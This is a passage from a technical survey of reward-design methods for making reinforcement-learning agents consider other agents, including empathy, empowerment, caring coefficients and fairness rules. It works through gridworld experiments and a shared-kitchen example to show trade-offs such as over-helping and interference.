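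In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 to them, their second 0.9, and so on. The less selfish the robot was, the more batteries it left for the human. The division was most equal at w = 0.5.

Both tests suit the method because the two agents gain and lose from the same things. But Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat is not. Two people can also disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious. The program that swaps the positions is handwritten, works with only one other agent, and uses the cat's position even when the robot can't see the cat. To partly correct wrong guesses, the paper suggests letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss.

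The update also includes effects on the other agent only one step ahead. Both own and other come from Q, which covers only the acting agent's return, so Q_emp leaves out the benefit of help that the agent could provide later. For example, a step towards a trapped person gets no credit because it leaves that person as trapped as before.

This may explain the results Tong and colleagues got when they tried the method in their gridworlds with a person in a vat. The agent freed the person when the vat was close to its shortest route, but did poorly when freeing the person required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that the method's capacity for empathy is not strong enough.

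### Inferring rewards from behavior

If another agent wants different things, its behavior may reveal them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for methods that infer a reward function from behavior. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply it to a pair of agents that take turns, one of which learns while the other follows a fixed policy. Their method has the following steps:

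1. The learning agent records the other agent's states and actions.
2. A neural network learns to predict the other agent's next action. It gives each action a score, and a higher score means that the action is more likely. The method treats these scores as the other agent's Q-values.
3. If the Q-values are right, the reward for a step is Q(s, a) − γ·max Q(s′, a′), the value of the action minus the discounted value of what follows. The method fits these rewards by giving a weight to each event on a short list, such as eating a pellet or opening a door.
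4. It rescales the weights to match the overall size of the learning agent's own, and trains that agent on a mixture of the two rewards. The proportions of the mixture change with the situation.

The list of events must be the same for both agents, but the weights can differ. The method could therefore represent a student's peanut allergy if contact with peanuts is on the list.

In two of the tests, only the learning agent can open a door, and it receives a reward of −1 for doing so. Each agent collects pellets of its own color. In the first layout, the other agent is locked in a room and can't reach its pellets. The method inferred that opening the door was worth 10.8 to the other agent, and the learning agent opened it.

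In the second layout, only one of the other agent's pellets is behind the door. The inferred weight for an open door was −2.3, as if the other agent disliked it, although it needed the door open to collect all its pellets. Because the inferred weight for the other agent's pellets was positive (3.2), the learning agent still opened the door, but a little less often. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay between the door opening and the benefit.

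Another test of the method used Pacman, where the learning agent earns 50 points for harming a ghost after eating a power pellet. The sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less than a selfish one did, and still won often. In the smallest maze, the inferred weight for harm to the ghost was −290, but the weight for taking a step was almost as large, at −257. These weights can't be checked against the ghost's true reward, because the ghost was programmed with a rule for chasing Pacman instead of a reward.

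Adding 100 to the score of every action in one state doesn't change the network's predictions. A student's choices can therefore show which action she prefers in a given kitchen, but the scores alone don't show which of two kitchens she would rather have. The considerate reward depends on that comparison, so such estimates need care. Describing her reward with a short list of events narrows the possibilities, but the estimate then depends on which events the designer chose.

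### Random rewards and the other agent's position

Tong and colleagues consider inverse reinforcement learning too complex and slow for this purpose. They also object that swapping positions assumes both agents have similar tasks. Their own method evaluates the other agent's position with random reward functions, an idea they take from attainable utility preservation. For each random reward Rᵢ, the agent learns a function Qᵢ from its ordinary moves in the environment:

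Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ·max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Because of the outer maximum, an estimate can rise but never fall. This is harmless in a deterministic gridworld, because the agent can repeat the best return it has found. If returns depended on chance, the estimates would reflect the luckiest outcomes.

The agent uses these functions twice, once for its own position and once for the other agent's:

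penalty(s, a) = (1/N) Σ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

empathy(s, a) = (1/N) Σ (Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅))

N is the number of random rewards, and s_other is the state from the other agent's position. As in attainable utility preservation, ∅ means doing nothing on this step. Tong and colleagues chose this baseline partly to avoid penalizing the agent several times for the same action.

The penalty counts only losses, while the empathy term counts gains as well. Suppose three random rewards have values of 5, 4 and 6 if the agent waits and 3, 5 and 6 if it acts. If these values are for the agent's own position, the penalty is (2 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. If they are for the other agent's position, the empathy term is (−2 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ −0.33. The full reward is the task reward minus the weighted penalty plus the weighted empathy term, all divided by the average of the two weights.

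Tong and colleagues tested the terms separately. In one layout, an empty vat stands on the shortest route to the goal. In another, a person is stuck in a vat that the agent can reach only by a detour.

| Reward | Empty vats left intact | People freed |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 0% |
| Task and penalty | 99.5% | 0% |
| Task and empathy | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

In a third layout, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest route. Because the penalty depends only on the agent's own abilities, it protected the vat but not the person. Adding it to the task reward cut the share of people freed from 98.7% to 0.3%.

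Unlike the position-swapping agent, this agent made the detour. Its reward includes the empathy term, so ordinary Q-learning propagates the benefit of a rescue back to the steps that lead to it.

The random rewards remove the need for shared goals, but the two agents must still have similar abilities, because Qᵢ measures what the acting agent could do in the other's place. Tong and colleagues justify this by arguing that agents sharing an environment can expect similar outcomes from interacting with it, but this is false for a tall robot and a short student.

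### Measuring control instead of value

Empowerment does without rewards altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train an assistant to increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, without estimating what the person wants. They add a multiple of the person's empowerment to the assistant's other rewards. In a state s, empowerment is

E(s) = max [H(S_T) − H(S_T | A)]

A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state it leads to, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The maximum is over all probability distributions the person could use to choose among the sequences. The bracketed expression is the information that the actions carry about the final state. Yang and colleagues measure this information for the person's actual behavior, without taking the maximum.

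If nothing depends on chance, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in T steps. On an open grid, a person who can stay put or move in four directions can reach 13 squares in two steps, so their empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. In a corner they can reach only 6 squares (2.6 bits), and with blocks on all sides they can reach only 1 (0 bits).

Du and colleagues compare this with goal inference in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which square the person wants to reach. With goal inference, the assistant keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's moves. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

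| Assistant's method | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the right one | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Inferring the person's goal works better than increasing their empowerment if the designer has a short list of possible goals that includes the right one. Without such a list, the assistant that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the person's actual goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so it left the block there. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block away.

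Calculating empowerment is slow, so for a test with real people Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of final positions in ten random simulations. Twenty participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot. They succeeded in 17% of attempts with an ordinary copilot and in 33% with one that was also rewarded for the substitute measure. But if this reward had too much weight, the copilot kept the craft from landing. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, so landing reduces the pilot's control even though it is the pilot's goal.

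*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports that in grids with more blocks, an assistant using the rough measure did worse than one that moved at random. An assistant using a neural-network estimate of empowerment did better, although all the humans in these tests were simulated.

The paper also proves that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average expected return. For a sufficiently long time horizon, √E ≤ k·J, where E is the total discounted empowerment over the whole run, J is the person's expected return averaged over all the reward functions they might have, and k depends on how reliably they choose good actions.

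The proof assumes that the possible reward functions are spread evenly and that the person can eventually reach every state. A student who starts in a kitchen full of spoiled food can't reach a state in which that food is fresh, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. The guarantee also applies to an average over everything a person might want, whereas a real person wants some things much more than others. In the paper's example, a family that decides to have a child will have fewer choices of vacation, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. The choice of person also matters, because Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that empowers its user can take control away from a bystander.

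### Five estimates for one socket

A small example shows how each method can go wrong. A kitchen has one power socket, behind the fridge, where the robot can reach it but the next student can't. The robot's charger is plugged in. Before leaving, the robot can spend one step replacing the charger with either a kettle or a food processor that has seven programs. The student wants tea.

| Method | What it requires | How the student ends up without tea |
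|---|---|---|
| Training a stand-in | Her goals and abilities, and a simulator | The designer assumed she wanted a smoothie, so the robot plugs in the food processor. |
| Swapping positions | Her position, and rewards that she shares with the robot | Electricity is valuable to the robot, so it leaves the charger plugged in for her. |
| Inferring rewards | Records of her behavior, and a list of events | The charger was always plugged in while the robot watched, so she drank juice. The robot infers that she likes juice and leaves the charger. |
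| Random rewards | Her position, and the robot's own experience of similar positions | In her place, the robot could easily change the plug itself. Its estimates hardly differ between the appliances, so it leaves the charger. |
| Empowerment | Her possible actions and their effects | The food processor can be off or run one of seven programs (3 bits), while the kettle can only be on or off (1 bit). The robot plugs in the food processor. |

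More data would correct some of these mistakes. The designer could ask the student what she drinks, or the robot could watch her on a day when the kettle is plugged in, but watching her for another month with the charger in the socket wouldn't help. More data wouldn't help the empowerment method either, because the food processor does give her more options.

Two of the papers therefore suggest combining methods, though neither tests its proposal. Du and colleagues propose an assistant that uses both goal inference and empowerment, since each succeeded where the other was weak. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a robot could begin with its own rewards when it first meets a new kind of agent, then use inverse reinforcement learning to learn how that agent differs.

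## How much weight other agents receive

The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ determine how far the robot should go out of its way for the student, even when the value function is accurate. Without discounting, only their ratio matters, because doubling both doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. With α₁ = 1, α₂ is the most extra steps the robot will take to save another agent one step. At α₂ = 0.5, the robot will take one extra step if this saves a student more than two. At α₂ = 3, it will take up to three extra steps to save her one.

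### What it takes to return a key

The clearest measurements come from the earlier test in which two agents need the same key to make a box. The test takes place in a gridworld called Craft-World, which also contains wood and a hammer to collect, and a factory that the key opens. When both agents acted at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found three behaviors as they raised α₂ and kept α₁ at 1.

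| Acting agent's behavior | Its return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent maximizes its own return plus α₂ times the second agent's, so the three behaviors score −24 − 123α₂, −25 − 33α₂ and −33 − 25α₂. Returning the key takes the acting agent 1 more step and raises the second agent's return by 90, so it becomes the better choice when α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first takes the acting agent another 8 steps and raises the second agent's return by another 8, so it is better than only returning the key when α₂ exceeds 1.

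An agent that gives another's steps only 2% of the weight of its own will therefore still return the key. A very small coefficient is enough to produce most of the benefit in this world. The switch at α₂ = 1 leaves the total at −58 because the two agents only trade places in the queue.

The value of 1/90 also depends on the −100 included in the second agent's −123 for the task it can't complete without the key. If that −100 had been −1,000, the first switching point would have been 1/990. The second switching point would not have moved, because both agents finish their boxes on either side of it.

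### When more caring lowers the total

In the sequential version of Craft-World, the second agent enters after the first has left, and the first agent has more ways to help. It can leave the key at either of two storage places, one near the door where the second agent enters. It can also carry a spare hammer and spare wood to the factory, though leaving the wood there lowers its own return by an extra 12. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01.

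At α₂ = 0, the first agent took the key with it, and the second couldn't make a box. When α₂ was just above 0, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which helped the second agent a lot at little or no loss to itself. As α₂ rose further, the first agent began to leave the key near the entrance and carry materials to the factory. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that this hard work helped the second agent only slightly and lowered the two agents' average return.

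The second agent could have fetched its own wood in the same number of steps or fewer. If the spare wood saves it 4 steps, the first agent will spend 12 extra steps on the delivery once α₂ is above 3, and the two agents together will use 8 more steps than they would without it.

They observed the same trend with their other formulas: as the coefficient rises, the acting agent's return falls or stays the same, while the others' return rises or stays the same. For a weighted sum, this follows from arithmetic. Let x be the acting agent's return and y the other's under the best policy for a coefficient α, and let x′ and y′ be the returns under the best policy for a higher coefficient α′. Each policy is the best for its own coefficient, so

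x + αy ≥ x′ + αy′

x′ + α′y′ ≥ x + α′y

Adding the two lines gives (α′ − α)(y′ − y) ≥ 0, so y′ cannot be lower than y. The first line then shows that x′ cannot be higher than x.

They also found that the sum of the two returns was highest at a middle value of the coefficient. With two agents, no discounting and an accurate value function, α₂ = 1 must be among the best values, because the acting agent then maximizes that sum. Below 1, the agent may pass up help that would raise the sum, and above 1 it may give help that lowers the sum.

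With more agents, the coefficient that treats everyone equally depends on the formula. In the doll experiment, α₂ was 10, but the average form divided this among six equally likely value functions. A step saved for one agent was therefore worth about 1.7 (10/6) of the acting agent's own steps.

### One coefficient for everyone

In the options form, where the agent is rewarded for the probability that the next agent can start its task, α₂ instead converts probability into steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe it as a budget, the amount of negative reward the agent will accept so that others can act.

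This explains why the agent in the mail room experiment left the key in more accessible places as α₂ rose. Giving one more agent access to the key raises the probability by 0.2, so the acting agent will walk up to 0.2·α₂ extra steps to do so. That limit is 0.2 steps at α₂ = 1, where 40% of the other agents had access, one step at α₂ = 5 (80%), and five steps at α₂ = 25 (100%).

Agent E, who can enter only the Common Area, gets access last. The reward gives E the same weight as everyone else, but helping E takes a longer walk that benefits nobody else. With a single coefficient, agents who take more effort to accommodate are the first to lose out. The designer can raise the coefficient for everyone, as in this experiment, or only for E.

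### Separate coefficients and the garden

To treat agents differently, the designer replaces the single F with a sum over agents. When the acting agent reaches a terminal state s′, it receives

α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′)

Vᵢⱼ is one of the value functions that agent i might have, and P(Vᵢⱼ) is its probability. Each agent's probabilities add up to 1, so a new student in the kitchen adds a term without reducing the weight of the others. The acting agent is agent 1 in the sum, so its coefficient α₁ applies to its own future tasks as well as its present one.

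A garden shows the effect. Three agents walk from the same start to the same exit, one after another, and lose 1 per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if someone walks through it. Agent 1 is the learner, with α₁ = α₃ = 1, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied only the coefficient for agent 2:

- At α₂ = 0, agent 1 walks through the garden.
- At α₂ = 1, it takes the longer path around.
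- At α₂ = 10, it also builds a fence, which costs it 50 and forces agent 3 to take the longer path too.

Suppose the longer path adds m steps, and agent 3 would walk through the garden if there were no fence. The fence then prevents agent 2 from losing 20, but reduces agent 1's return by 50 and agent 3's by m. Agent 1 builds it if 20α₂ > 50 + m. If m = 4, agent 1 builds the fence for any α₂ above 2.7, and the total return of the three agents falls by 50 + 4 − 20 = 34.

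Part of this loss falls on agent 3, even though its coefficient hasn't changed. Its four extra steps still count as 4 in agent 1's reward, but the damage to the garden now counts as 200. A high weight for one agent thus reduces the influence of all the others, and a designer who sets the coefficients one at a time can easily overlook this.

The fence would be worth building if four more agents were going to walk through the garden. It would then prevent a loss of 80 at a total cost of 50 + 16 = 66, and agent 1 would build it at α₂ = 1. Raising the coefficient to 10 has the same effect as pretending that the garden's owner loses 200 each time an agent walks through.

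### Rules that favor the worst-off

Fixed coefficients favor particular people regardless of who turns out to need help. In their paper on pluralistic alignment, which concerns AI systems that serve people with different values, Alamdari and colleagues list, but did not test, alternatives in which the weights depend on how well each person is doing.

The simplest is the worst-off rule, the maximin form described earlier. The 2021 preprint multiplies each agent's expected return by that agent's coefficient before taking the minimum:

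minᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′)

Raising a student's coefficient gives her more priority, as intended, if returns are negative. A student with a return of −8 and a coefficient of 2 counts as −16, so the robot helps her before a student with a return of −10 and a coefficient of 1. If returns are positive, the designer would have to lower a student's coefficient to give her more priority. If the two students have returns of 8 and 10 and both coefficients are 1, the robot helps the first student. Raising her coefficient to 2 makes her count as 16, so the robot helps the other student instead.

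A less extreme alternative is the generalized Gini rule, which gives larger weights to agents with lower expected returns but still counts the others. The designer assigns the weights to ranks rather than to particular agents, so the largest weight goes to whichever agent is worst off in a given state, the next largest to the second worst off, and so on. Equal weights give the average, and a weight of 1 for the lowest rank and 0 for the others gives the worst-off rule.

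In the frying pan example, the three students' returns were −5, −5 and −20 with the pan by the stove, and −9, −9 and −13 with it on the low shelf. Let the worst-off student have weight w and the other two share the rest equally.

By the stove: −20w − 5(1 − w) = −5 − 15w

On the shelf: −13w − 9(1 − w) = −9 − 4w

The shelf is better if 11w > 4, that is, if w is above about 0.36. With equal weights, w is 0.33, so a slight priority for the worst-off student is enough to change the robot's choice.

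The Gini rule also works with the locked-out student, whose fixed return of −50 made the stove and the shelf score the same under the worst-off rule. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from worst off to best off, the stove scores −27.5 and the shelf −26.6, so the robot still puts the pan on the shelf. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change, because the score still depends only on the final state.

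### Returns without a common scale

All these rules combine numbers from different agents that may not be comparable. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents may gain rewards at very different scales, which they call a classic philosophical problem. A designer might try to correct for this with the caring coefficients, but they concede that suitable coefficients may be hard to determine.

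The difficulty is that many different value functions describe the same behavior. A person who maximizes her expected return makes the same choices if all her rewards are ten times as large, or if she gets a bonus for finishing a task she was always going to finish. Overman and Bayati put the general point this way: reward functions like those in attainable utility preservation are meaningful only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The robot's choice of where to put the pan can depend on both:

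- Multiply student C's returns by ten, so that she has −200 with the pan by the stove and −130 with it on the shelf. The average now favors the shelf instead of the stove.
- Add 20 to C's returns instead, which makes them 0 and 7. The average still favors the stove, but the worst-off rule now favors the stove too, because C is no longer the worst-off student.

C's preferences are the same in every case. The average depends on the scale factor because it compares one person's gains with another's losses. The worst-off rule depends on both the scale factor and the constant because it compares how well off people are.

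Neither change affects whether C is worse off than she was at the start. The reduction-only form therefore needs no common scale to identify states in which nobody has lost anything. It needs one as soon as somebody loses, because it then has to weigh that loss against the robot's effort and other people's losses.

The gridworlds mostly avoid the problem because everyone loses 1 per step. The garden is an exception, because its loss of 20 treats upsetting the owner as equivalent to 20 steps. Only the product of the coefficient and the loss affects agent 1's choice, so the coefficient alone can't be used to judge how considerate an agent is. For example, a coefficient of 10 with a loss of 20 has the same effect as a coefficient of 100 with a loss of 2.

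A designer could rescale everyone's returns so that each person's worst possible outcome is 0 and their best is 1. This gives everyone equal influence over the robot, but it can give equal harms different weights. For example, if one student's return can vary only between −9 and −8, while an allergic student's can vary between −50 and −10, then after rescaling, one lost step for the first student counts as much as forty for the second.

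Alamdari and colleagues also suggest a voting method for combining the value functions of people within a group. A vote that uses only each person's ranking of the outcomes does not require their values to share a common scale. Two of the three students prefer the pan by the stove, so the stove wins by majority, whether C loses 7 steps or 700. This protects the group against a member with inflated values, but it ignores real differences in how much people have at stake. The designer still has to choose a coefficient for the group and decide whether a group of fifty should count for more than a group of five.

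### Coefficients below zero

The formula allows coefficients to be zero or negative. If a person's coefficient is zero, the agent is indifferent to her, as agent 1 was when it walked through the garden. With a negative coefficient, the agent gains from her losses. At −1, it would take up to one extra step for every extra step it could make her take, for example by hiding the hammer as well as keeping the key.

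Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use the method in this way. They add that separate coefficients make unfair treatment as easy to systematize as fair treatment. A designer could also use the method in this way by accident, by recording other people's steps as positive costs and forgetting to reverse the sign.

A ban on negative coefficients would rule out some innocent uses. In one example, an agent gives a negative coefficient to a deer's option of eating the vegetables, so it builds a fence to stop the deer. But the same calculation could lead an agent to fence out a person whose plans the designer dislikes. As a safeguard, the 2021 preprint proposes testing a trained policy in many varied simulations before anyone uses it, and notes that this isn't foolproof. Such tests would probably catch a reversed sign, but they wouldn't stop a designer who wanted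 the harmful behavior.

### Putting the task first

Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid exchange rates by ranking the objectives, with the agent's task first and the avoidance of side effects second. The user specifies a slack, which is the largest loss in expected return on the task that they will accept. The agent then chooses the policy with the smallest penalty for side effects among those whose expected return on the task is within the slack of the best possible.

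They give three reasons for preferring this to a weighted sum. In the settings they have in mind, the task takes priority. The two objectives may have different units, such as the time it takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Weights also need careful tuning, and they don't guarantee how well the agent will do its task.

An algorithm can estimate how much slack is needed. It finds the best expected return on the task, disables every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best return again. The difference is the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid all side effects. If pushing the box across the rug takes 10 steps and going around takes 13, the slack is 3. If there is no way around, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose a limit.

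Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with a box-pushing robot and a simulated car that could splash pedestrians. When side effects were avoidable, the estimated slack was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. Raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimate tended to reduce side effects and made little difference to the task's cost.

They also compared their method with a weighted sum, using the best of several weights between 0.1 and 0.9. When the agent learned the penalties from feedback, the weighted sum performed poorly however much feedback the agent got. With a perfect model of the penalties, it did much better, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew about every side effect in advance. The comparison therefore shows that this weighted sum performed badly when the learned penalties contained errors. It doesn't show that weighted sums fail in general, especially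 as the experimenters tried no weight above 0.9.

A slack also has a drawback, because the agent will use all of it for a tiny improvement. In the paper's example, giving up 25% of the best return leaves an expected penalty of 3, and giving up 50% removes the penalty. An agent with a 50% slack gives up 50%, even if the user would have preferred to accept the penalty.

The slack also protects the owner of the task more than anyone else. Suppose the robot needs three more steps to disinfect the kitchen for the allergic student. With a slack of 2, it won't take those steps, even though she can't cook otherwise. With caring coefficients of 1, it would, because disinfecting the kitchen saves her far more than three steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and an allergy probably falls outside that limit. The ranking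 also doesn't remove the problem of scale between people, since the penalty must still add up harms to everyone affected.

### Adjusting the weight as the agent works

The designer could also specify how often harm may occur, and let the weight follow from that. Overman and Bayati do this for a penalty similar to the one in attainable utility preservation. After each action, the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight λ of the penalty:

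new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − τ)

Here τ is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The increase from one harmful action offsets the decreases from nineteen harmless ones, so λ stays steady when one action in twenty does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T actions is at most

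τ + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose a default action such as waiting. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 2 and η = 0.1, the second term is 21/T, or about 0.02 after 1,000 actions. The bound holds however the environment changes, but it assumes that the default action is harmless and that the agent can see the loss after every action. In a shared kitchen, the robot would rarely see it, because the students arrive after it has gone.

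In one test, an agent crosses a grid where animals are plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. The agent does harm when it enters a cell that contains animals. The table compares a fixed weight of 0.2 with an adjusted weight that has a target rate of 0.225, over 70 steps in each season.

| Season and weight | Animals harmed | Longest wait | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed | 88 | 24 steps | 34 |
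| Summer, adjusted | 61 | 14 steps | 24 |
| Winter, fixed | 19 | 33 steps | 19 |
| Winter, adjusted | 55 | 12 steps | 36 |

The adjusted weight reduced harm to the animals in summer but nearly tripled it in winter. Overman and Bayati consider the winter result the right trade-off, because the agent explored more of the grid when there was less to harm. But the harm rose because the weight keeps falling as long as the agent does less harm than the target allows, so the agent tends to do as much harm as the target allows. These results come from single runs chosen to illustrate the difference.

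The guarantee covers only the average, so a robot could meet a target of 5% while inconveniencing the same student every time. The authors also caution that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since even one may be too many.

### Putting harm to others first

The opposite ranking places other people ahead of the task. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) argues for this ranking on the grounds that fixed penalties are weak. The title refers to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should care about people as a mother cares about her child.

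In Balogh's simulated world, people get thirsty and ask a network for water. The network can serve them within two steps or carry on with its own task. It earns a reward R = 3 for serving someone and r for its own task, and it incurs a penalty c for neglecting a request. It therefore neglects the request whenever r > R + c. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 raises this threshold from 13 to 1,003, but no finite penalty prevents neglect for every possible r.

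A fixed penalty c can be enough if the network's own values are bounded. Suppose they always lie between −M and M. In the worst case, the network assigns a value of M to a harmful action and −M to the best harmless one. The harmless action then scores higher only if M − c < −M, so c must be greater than 2M.

The same reasoning applies to a caring coefficient. A robot that can never save itself more than 100 steps would need a coefficient above 100 to avoid making anyone else take even one extra step. But with the average form, that coefficient would also make the robot take up to 100 extra steps to save someone else one step, just as the Craft-World agent hauled wood. A coefficient large enough to prevent all harm therefore makes sense only with the reduction-only form, which doesn't reward the robot for helping.

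Balogh replaces the penalty with a veto. A separate measure scores every action from 0 to 1 according to the worst harm that the network can still guarantee to avoid after taking it. An action that leads to no harm scores 1, a missed request scores 0.2, and poisoning scores 0. The network may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. The network's own reward decides only between the permitted actions, so it can't outweigh the veto, however large it becomes.

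This guarantee depends on a correct model of what each action leads to, and Balogh demonstrates it only in small worlds where the definition of harm is fixed in advance. Unlike a weighted sum, the veto also does not account for how many people an action harms. If an action affects several people, its score is the lowest of their individual scores, so neglecting two people scores the same as neglecting one. When some harm is unavoidable, the network's own reward may therefore determine how many people suffer it.

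With a veto, the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh the robot's gains against other agents' losses, but does have to draw a line between harm and inconvenience. Wherever the robot leaves the frying pan, some student has to walk further than if it were elsewhere. The robot may never be able to move the pan if one extra step counts as harm, but if only a missed meal counts, it can leave the pan at the far end of the kitchen to save itself a step.

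## When consideration becomes interference or unwanted help

A robot can maximize the considerate reward as designed and still cause problems in the kitchen. It may take twelve steps to save a student four, keep one student away from the food so that another can have it later, or help a student it knows about in a way that harms one it doesn't. These failures come from different parts of the reward, and a change that prevents one can make another worse.

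### Paying for gains

Over-helping means doing work for others that takes more effort than it is worth to them, or that they did not ask for. It comes from the part of the reward given for raising another agent's value. Hauling wood to the factory in Craft-World and fencing the garden both took more effort than they were worth, and the agents did this work only when the coefficient was high.

A lower coefficient prevents wasteful help but not unwanted help. In the Cookies example, the robot spent one step turning on the oven, which saved the next agent, a student, two steps. If the student will bake only with probability p, the robot expects to save her 2p steps, so with coefficients of 1 it turns on the oven whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.6, the oven goes unused four times in ten. The wasted energy, the fire risk, and the student's annoyance that the robot decided what she would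 make don't affect its choice unless the designer has included them in some agent's reward.

The reduction-only formula stops both kinds of over-helping because it doesn't reward gains. But it compares the final state with a reference state, and a badly chosen reference state gives the robot a reason to interfere with other people.

### A dish on a conveyor belt

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define interference as any departure from a default policy, such as doing nothing, for a purpose other than the task. To find out whether an auxiliary reward encourages this, they remove the task reward and look at what remains. If r_aux is the auxiliary reward, a policy π then collects

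W(π) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ·r_aux(s₁) + γ²·r_aux(s₂) + …]

An agent has an interference incentive if some policy has a higher W than the default policy. It would then have a reason to depart from the default even without a task.

The test uses the sushi restaurant described earlier. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent must reach a goal square, and the fastest route leaves the dish alone. To keep the dish, the agent has to take a longer route and move it off the belt. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the trained agents moved the dish off the belt.

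| Auxiliary reward | Exact calculation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| Return to the initial state | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no reference state | 1 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, never-acting reference state | 0 | 0.05 |

Without a reference state, the agent takes the dish because some of its possible future tasks need it. The agent rewarded for returning to the initial state leaves the dish alone, but only because it can't get back to that state whatever it does, so its auxiliary reward is always zero.

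A model with two states shows how common the incentive is. In state 0 the dish is on the belt, and in state 1 the customer has eaten it. The agent can let the dish go, which leads to state 1 for good, or hold on to it and stay in state 0. The next task is to reach state 0 with probability F(0) or state 1 with probability F(1). An agent that holds on to the dish can still reach either state, so it keeps both options open. Krakovna and colleagues show that it has an interference incentive whenever

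F(0) > (1 − γ)·F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the incentive disappears only if the next task is at least 100 times as likely to need the eaten dish as the uneaten one.

The reference state s′ removes the incentive to interfere. In a deterministic environment, a future task is worth min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)), which is never higher than Vᵢ(s′). An agent that follows the default policy gets Vᵢ(s′) in full at every step, so no other policy can collect more auxiliary reward.

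### The last portion of curry

The considerate reward has the same weakness when other people act while the robot works. Suppose the fridge holds one last portion of curry. Student A comes in to eat it while the robot is making its salad, and student B will be hungry later. Each student needs 2 steps to heat the curry or 20 to cook something else. The designer has given each student's value function a probability of one half.

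If the robot lets A eat, she has nothing left to do, so her value is 0, and B's is −20. If the robot stands in front of the fridge until A gives up, the curry is still there at the end, and each student's value is −2.

| Form of F | A eats | Robot blocks A | Gain from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −10 | −2 | 8 |
| Worst case | −20 | −2 | 18 |
| Reductions only, initial state as reference | −11 | −2 | 9 |
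| Reductions only, never-acting state as reference | −10 | −11 | −1 |

With coefficients of 1 and no discounting, a robot with the average form will block A if doing so takes fewer than 8 extra steps. If a designer switched to the reduction-only form with the initial state as its reference to prevent unwanted help, the incentive to block A would be slightly stronger. That form penalizes the robot for B's loss, which the robot didn't cause, and ignores what A gains by eating.

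Part of the problem is double counting. After the robot blocks A, each student's value function includes the return from getting the curry, although only one of them can get it. A single value function for the students' combined return avoids this mistake, and the robot lets A eat. The combined value is −20 if A eats and −22 if the robot blocks her, since one student then heats the curry and the other still has to cook.

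But suppose B is on crutches and needs 60 steps to cook. The combined value is now −60 if A eats, and −22 if the robot blocks A and B gets to the fridge first. The robot therefore blocks A again. Some people would approve, since B needs the curry more. Still, the designer asked only for a salad, and the robot is also deciding who gets to eat the curry.

Using the never-acting state as the reference removes the incentive to block A. A would have eaten the curry if the robot had done nothing, so the reference values are 0 for A and −20 for B. When A eats, B's value doesn't fall below its reference, and the robot loses nothing. If the robot blocks A, her value falls from 0 to −2, and the robot gets no credit for what B gains. The argument about the sushi applies to any set of value functions. The lower of V(s′) and the reference value can't exceed the reference value, so at any given moment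 the default outcome has the highest possible F.

### What the better reference states cost

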